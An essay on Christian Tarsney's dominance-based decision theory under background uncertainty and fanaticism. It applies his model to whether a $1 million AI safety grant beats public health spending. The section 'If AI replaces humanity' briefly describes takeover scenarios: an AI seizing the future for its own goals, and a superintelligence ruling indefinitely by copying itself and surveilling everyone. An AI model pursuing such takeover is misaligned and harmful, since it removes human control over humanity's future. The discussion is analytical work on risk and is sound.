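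Uncertainty about the background counts towards these totals only if it is independent of the choice and its payoff. That excludes most of our uncertainty about civilization's far future, which the grant is meant to change. Uncertainty about which beings are conscious and how much welfare they can have is also a problem, because the answers would affect both the background and the value of the future that the grant might save. The theorems apply directly only to the uncertainty that would remain if we knew those answers. This could still be enormous, but it is harder to estimate than the number of animals or galaxies.

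Some people would find it fanatical to require action on a one-in-a-billion chance, even if the option dominates. Tarsney replies that the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities. If a seemingly Pascalian gamble turns out to dominate, we have a better argument for taking it.

### Objections to the rule

Tarsney uses the story of Methuselah to explain how what we ought to do for people on Earth could depend on our uncertainty about distant galaxies we can never affect, which seems absurd. Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a box that, after Methuselah chooses, will give him a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000,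 so the safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years. He has a 50 per cent chance of getting at least that many if he plays safe and a 50.2 per cent chance if he gambles, and gambling also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total. It now seems clear that he should gamble, even though his choice doesn't affect how many years the box adds. For someone who gives everyone's welfare equal weight, the rest of the universe plays the same role as the box.

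This reply is persuasive for people who care about the total amount of value. It is less persuasive for people who care about the difference they make themselves, because the odds of making that difference are the same with or without the box. They could accept that the Tails ticket is better than the Heads ticket and still deny that distant galaxies should affect where the $1 million goes.

The proposal can also conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle, which holds that an option is better if it gives every person a better prospect. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2024 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill, uses this principle in an argument for a form of fanaticism. Suppose you can give a benefit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit.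 Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would gain more from the second option. Yet if each benefit is worth about one life and the background has a scale of only 1,000 lives, Tarsney's proposal permits the first. With a scale of 10⁹ lives, the conflict nearly disappears, because the second option dominates once its benefits are about 0.05 per cent larger. The conflict returns if the population is large enough and the probability correspondingly small.

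Anyone who rejects fanaticism will face some version of this problem, but accepting fanaticism has serious drawbacks too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an agent who accepts it must prefer some gambles to every one of their possible outcomes. Such an agent will sometimes pay to avoid information, or make a series of choices certain to turn out worse than another available series.

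Another complaint is that the proposal permits too much when background uncertainty is small. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with dominance, though it recommends dominance as a backup where expected values fail. Tarsney thinks real people are almost always uncertain enough to avoid the problem. Even someone who cares only about their own village is usually so uncertain about its future welfare that the stakes of an ordinary choice are small by comparison. But this makes good behaviour depend on ignorance, because someone who learned exactly how much value the universe contained would again be permitted to prefer a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 people to saving 1,000 for certain.

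A more cautious reader can reject Tarsney's radical rule, keep the accepted one, and still reach his conclusion about ordinary options. Standard expected utility theory requires people to maximize the expectation of some increasing function of lives saved, but it doesn't say which function, so it permits both extreme caution and extreme boldness. As Tarsney points out, everyone who accepts that theory must also avoid dominated options. With enough background uncertainty, they must therefore rank ordinary options almost exactly by expected value, whatever their attitude to risk.

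A few philosophers reject even the accepted rule of stochastic dominance. One challenge uses the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so that its expected value is infinite. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne consider two such lotteries, arranged so that each pays its minimum exactly when the other does not. A third lottery, slightly better than a standard one, dominates both of them, yet the average of the two dominates the third. Lauwers and Vallentyne find this not believable. Tarsney replies that the average really is better than either lottery, since it pays 3, 5, 9 and so on, one more than the standard prizes.

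Others object to the rule when some prizes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose one ticket gives A on heads and B on tails, while another gives an improved B on heads and an improved A on tails. The second ticket dominates, but its prize is not better than the first ticket's whichever way the coin lands. Some philosophers conclude that you may take either ticket. Tarsney sees no reason why it should matter which prize goes with which side of the coin. Neither challenge directly affects his model of the grant, in which all values are finite and comparable.

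An infinite universe would be a more serious problem, because the sum of background value and payoff might then have no definite size. Tarsney admits that extending his results to this case would require a good theory of infinite value, and nobody has one yet. But dominance can still give some guidance where expected value gives none. If both grants leave the chances of infinitely good and infinitely bad worlds unchanged, we can compare the grants on the assumption that the total is finite.

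### Tarsney's later work

A later version of the argument has appeared in *Noûs*, listed by the University of Toronto as *Expected Value, to a Point*. Tarsney still uses background uncertainty to separate ordinary choices from Pascalian ones, and he says this distinction is incompatible with a commitment in principle to maximizing expected value. But he stresses how little it departs from standard theory. Someone could accept the distinction and still believe that moral agents must maximize the expectation of some increasing function of moral value.

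*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) considers the opposite view, that we should always prefer a large enough sure good to a small enough chance of something better. The online post *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* lists three principles that this view conflicts with: every outcome could be better or worse, getting a better outcome for certain beats getting a worse one for certain, and a series of improvements can never lead to something worse than the starting point.

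A series of trades shows the conflict. Suppose an anti-fanatic holds that a sure gain of some fixed size always outweighs a one-in-a-million change in the odds, however much is at stake. She starts with a wonderful future for certain, and is offered the sure gain in return for moving one millionth of the probability to a terrible future. By her standard, each such trade is an improvement. But after a million of them, the terrible future is certain and she has only the million fixed gains in return. If that future is terrible enough, she is worse off than when she started.

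This doesn't prove that we must be fanatics. Tarsney shows that a similar argument supports a weak form of fanaticism, but only with more contentious premises. He recommends that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive take an intermediate position and have incomplete preferences, which rank neither the sure good nor the long shot above the other but don't rank them as equal either. This fits the dominance rule, which permits either choice when the probability falls below the threshold. It fits less easily with *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, a paper by Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears that argues against many forms of incomparability in the moral ranking of outcomes and gambles.

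## The grant spent on AI safety

A donor worried about existential risk might prefer to spend the $1 million on AI safety, meaning research and policy work to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Tarsney says little about this case. He remarks that research on aligning AI with human values could both make civilization more likely to survive the next thousand years and improve the lives of whoever is alive after that. He models only one objective at a time, because he expects that one of a grant's effects will usually be worth many times more than the others. He also lists artificial superintelligence among the risks that space settlement offers little or no protection against. If he is right, a donor who fears AI cannot assume that nullifying events will become rare once humanity has spread to other stars.

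Tarsney does not calculate the value of a grant to AI safety, so applying his model to one is an inference. The grant's value depends mostly on *p*, because it is proportional to *p* and estimates of *p* differ by a factor of millions.

### How far $1 million might reduce the risk

Tarsney derives his floor of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ by dividing up humanity's working hours, not from any actual programme. His higher figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from a 2017 article by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd estimated that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, for example from 4 to 3 per cent. If that reduction is spread evenly over 100,000 grants of $1 million, each grant cuts the risk by one in ten million. An early grant would cut it by more if early money does more good. But Todd's estimate is a round-number judgement, and it covers extinction from any cause.

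In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, within a century. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of one in 100,000. If each million dollars reduces the risk equally, *p* is 10⁻⁸.

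The first of these assumptions is cautious compared with the surveys Greaves and MacAskill cite. The median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent both in a 2018 study of 352 AI researchers and in a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. With a risk of 5 per cent and the same 1 per cent success rate, *p* would be 5 × 10⁻⁷. But both surveys are much older than today's AI systems, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting catastrophes. The success rate has even less support, because nobody has any data on how effective $1 billion of spending is at preventing AI catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for any of this.

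Their estimate also depends on how little the world was spending. In 2021 they knew of only one major foundation that made AI risk a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year. They are unsure whether their argument would still work if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best longtermist projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly distinguish the limited view that the standard arguments support from an expansive one that would justify far greater investment. An estimate of *p* applies to the next $1 million, so it should change as the field grows and as the risk rises or falls.

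The case for rejecting the floor is stronger than the case for accepting any particular higher number. Greaves and MacAskill describe assumptions on which AI safety would do less good than bed nets: a future of only 10¹⁴ people, a 0.001 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and $1 billion that prevents only 0.001 per cent of such catastrophes. They think it would be unreasonable to believe all three. Yet the last two imply a *p* of 10⁻¹³, five times Tarsney's floor.

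### What the grant needs to beat public health

If humanity never settles the stars and Earth continues to produce 600,000 valons a year, the grant is worth about 600,000 × *p*/*r* valons. If *p* is 10⁻⁷, AI safety beats public health whenever *r* is below about 0.06, or one nullifying event every 17 years. That threshold is six times the highest rate that Tarsney considers plausible. If *p* is 10⁻⁸, *r* must be below 0.006 for AI safety to win. Martin Rees gives humanity even odds of surviving the century, which implies a rate slightly above 0.006, so on his view public health would narrowly win.

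Another calculation counts only people now alive, all of whom an AI catastrophe could kill. Tarsney's model omits this loss because it leaves out the next thousand years. If 8 billion people each lost 30 years of healthy life, the loss would be 240 billion life years, or 24 million valons. A grant with a one in 24 million chance (about 4 × 10⁻⁸) of preventing those deaths would therefore do as much good as the public health grant. Todd's figure is above this threshold, but Greaves and MacAskill's is below it.

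| Basis for *p* | *p* | Without settlement, AI safety wins if *r* is below | Value to people now alive (valons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's floor | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000000012 | 0.0000005 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate | 10⁻⁸ | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Todd's estimate for all extinction risks | 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 | 2.4 |
| A 5 per cent risk, 1 per cent of it preventable for $1 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 | 12 |

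The break-even point may be easier to judge as a success rate. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent, $1 billion must prevent about one in 1,200 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it must prevent one in 24. Either way, the calculation assumes that the catastrophe would come soon and kill nearly everyone. A donor can find it convincing without being a longtermist.

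The figures for the far future need a correction, because preventing an AI catastrophe does not ensure that civilization lasts a thousand years. Suppose the risk from other causes is 20 per cent a century, the level Thorstad uses to represent the pessimists. Humanity then has only a 13 per cent chance of surviving the nine centuries after this one, so a reduction of 10⁻⁷ in the near-term risk gives a *p* of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. If *r* stays at the same high level, the grant is worth 3.6 valons. A reduction of 10⁻⁸ would be worth only 0.36 valons, and public health would be the better use of the money.

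That comparison still leaves out the next thousand years, which matter more when the far future is worth so little. Even at 20 per cent risk a century, Earth's expected output over that period is about 240 million valons. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving that value is worth 2.4 valons, enough to put AI safety ahead again. The people who benefit would mostly be born after the donor's death, but they would not belong to the far future as Tarsney defines it.

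These margins are narrow. Tarsney's main conclusions could hold even with a much higher near-term benchmark, but here a near-term project ten times better than vitamin A supplements would easily exceed the 2.4 valons for people now alive, even on Todd's figure. In the case without settlement, such a project would lower the threshold for *r* from 0.06 to 0.006.

Greaves and MacAskill think the case for AI safety also applies to choosing a career. They imagine a graduate, Adam, who can train either as an AI safety researcher or as a development economist. In Tarsney's conversion, $1 million pays for ten years of work, so a forty-year career counts as four grants. The break-even points stay the same if Adam's work as an economist would also do four times as much good as the public health grant. But a career adds a complication, because someone else might have done the job almost as well.

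### One donor's chance of making a difference

With *p* at its lowest value, the grant's lead depended on space settlement and a very low *r*. With *p* at 10⁻⁷, the grant can lead without either assumption, so a sceptic can no longer object that its value depends on an improbable future. But whatever we expect the future to be like, $1 million will still almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens.

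One in ten million may not be small enough to count as fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. At that rate, a 50-mile drive carries a one-in-ten-million risk. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines longtermist projects but not seat belts, voting or safer nuclear reactors. But he also thinks it naive to insist that reducing existential risk should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion, which is a twentieth of Tarsney's floor.

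The comparison with seat belts is weaker than it looks. Someone who always wears one makes thousands of journeys, so over a lifetime the habit prevents a substantial risk. A donor who makes a single grant has nothing to add it to, unless other people's grants count too.

Greaves and MacAskill come close to saying that donors should think of their gifts as part of a joint effort, though they do not argue for this outright. They note that $1 billion has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is well within the range of risks that sensible people act on. An individual's chance is far smaller. If $10 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 cuts it by one in a hundred billion. (They mistakenly give one in ten billion.) They say they are inclined to trust our intuitions about what society should do and to distrust our intuitions about very low probabilities.

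A stronger argument is that ignoring small contributions can defeat everyone's purposes. Imagine a thousand donors with $1 million each, who would all gladly pool their money for a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If each decides that their own share of that chance, one in 100 million, is too small to matter, nobody gives, and they lose a chance they all wanted to take.

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers what happens if we deliberately ignore tiny probabilities. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this "probability discounting" and explains that philosophers have proposed it as a response to cases such as Pascal's Mugging. Kosonen argues that people who adopt it should still be longtermists.

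The AI case suggests how that could be true. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million must still take a 5 per cent or even a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe seriously. They can also ignore Dyson spheres, because the case for the grant no longer depends on them. The cut-off rules out the grant only if it applies to the difference that one donor makes. Whether it should apply to that difference depends on whether donors may take into account what others do.

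Kosonen discusses two theories that might allow this. Under rule utilitarianism, we should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, and a rule of ignoring small contributions would have bad results. Under evidential decision theory, we should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. If your decision to give is evidence that a thousand similar donors will also give, it is a thousand times better news than your gift alone.

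Rule utilitarianism abandons Tarsney's assumption that the right act is the one with the best consequences, since your grant still has only its own effects. Evidential decision theory helps only if other donors think as you do, and many philosophers deny that we should choose an act because of what it indicates about things it does not cause. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Counting this year's donors to one organization would give very different probabilities from counting everyone who will ever work on AI safety.

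Even a very generous choice of group would not help Pascal's mugger, which makes this last problem less serious. If a billion people each faced a mugger whose promise had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one promise was genuine would be only 10⁻²¹. The AI grant is different because it belongs to an effort that could plausibly succeed. A donor who maximizes expected value does not need this argument, and Tarsney's dominance rule requires no more background uncertainty for a small share of a project than for the whole.

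### If AI replaces humanity

In Tarsney's model, the grant succeeds if the part of the universe we can reach contains an intelligent civilization in a thousand years. An AI that displaced humanity might build such a civilization. If it did, the takeover would count as survival in the model, and a grant that prevented it would have a *p* of zero.

Greaves and MacAskill take this possibility seriously. In the best-known takeover scenario, the AI settles the stars in pursuit of its own goals, so the future may contain a vast population of AIs. They also describe an authoritarian state that uses superintelligence to dominate the world, and whose leader then hands power to an AI with the same ideology. In both cases, there will be a large future either way, so what matters is how good it is.

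The model can accommodate this if we change the target state from any civilization to one that humans still control. Tarsney intends the model to apply to other lasting changes, such as better institutions or values, and he defines the yearly values as differences between the target state and its alternative. That difference is the full value of civilization if the alternative is an empty planet, but we must subtract whatever a civilization of AIs is worth if one would take our place.

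If an AI civilization on Earth would be nine-tenths as valuable as a human one, the yearly difference falls to 60,000 valons, and with *p* at 10⁻⁷ the threshold for *r* drops from 0.06 to 0.006. If the AI civilization would be as bad as the human one would be good, the difference doubles and the threshold rises to 0.12. If it would be better than ours, preventing it would do harm. The value of an AI civilization depends heavily on whether AIs would have experiences that matter morally. Tarsney raises the same question about simulated minds and is unsure whether we should simply multiply the value of their lives by the probability that they count.

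The rate of nullifying events, *r*, may also change. Tarsney expects it to be higher for reforming institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it themselves. Rule by AI could be an exception. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a superintelligence in power could copy itself, would never age and could watch everyone, so its rule might last as long as civilization. Preventing the wrong AI from taking power could then make as lasting a difference as preventing extinction.

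This also makes AI safety attractive to some people who see no point in ensuring that humanity survives. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness has no reason to make it longer, but still has a reason to make it less bad. The same is true of people who think nobody is harmed if future people never exist. The argument does not apply if the AI wipes out humanity and has no experiences of its own, because that outcome is morally much the same as extinction.

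### Work that fails or backfires

Because *p* is the difference between two probabilities, it can be zero or negative. Tarsney notes this but adds that nobody would consider the grant unless they thought *p* was positive. Whether *p* is positive is a serious question for AI safety research. The research might achieve nothing. It might also make AI systems more useful and so speed up the development of dangerous ones, or give companies false confidence in systems they should not release.

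Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their view is reasonable for the field as a whole, but it also matters how much more likely the work is to succeed. Suppose $1 million has a one-in-ten-million chance of affecting whether a catastrophe happens, and that any effect has a 55 per cent chance of being helpful and a 45 per cent chance of being harmful. Then *p* is only 10⁻⁸, and the benefit to people now alive no longer matches that of the public health grant.

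For *p* to fall to Tarsney's floor, the chances of help and harm would have to match to within one part in five million, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But *p* becomes negative if harm is even slightly more likely than help. For donors who cannot yet tell which projects help, Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research on that question or saving the money until a better opportunity appears.
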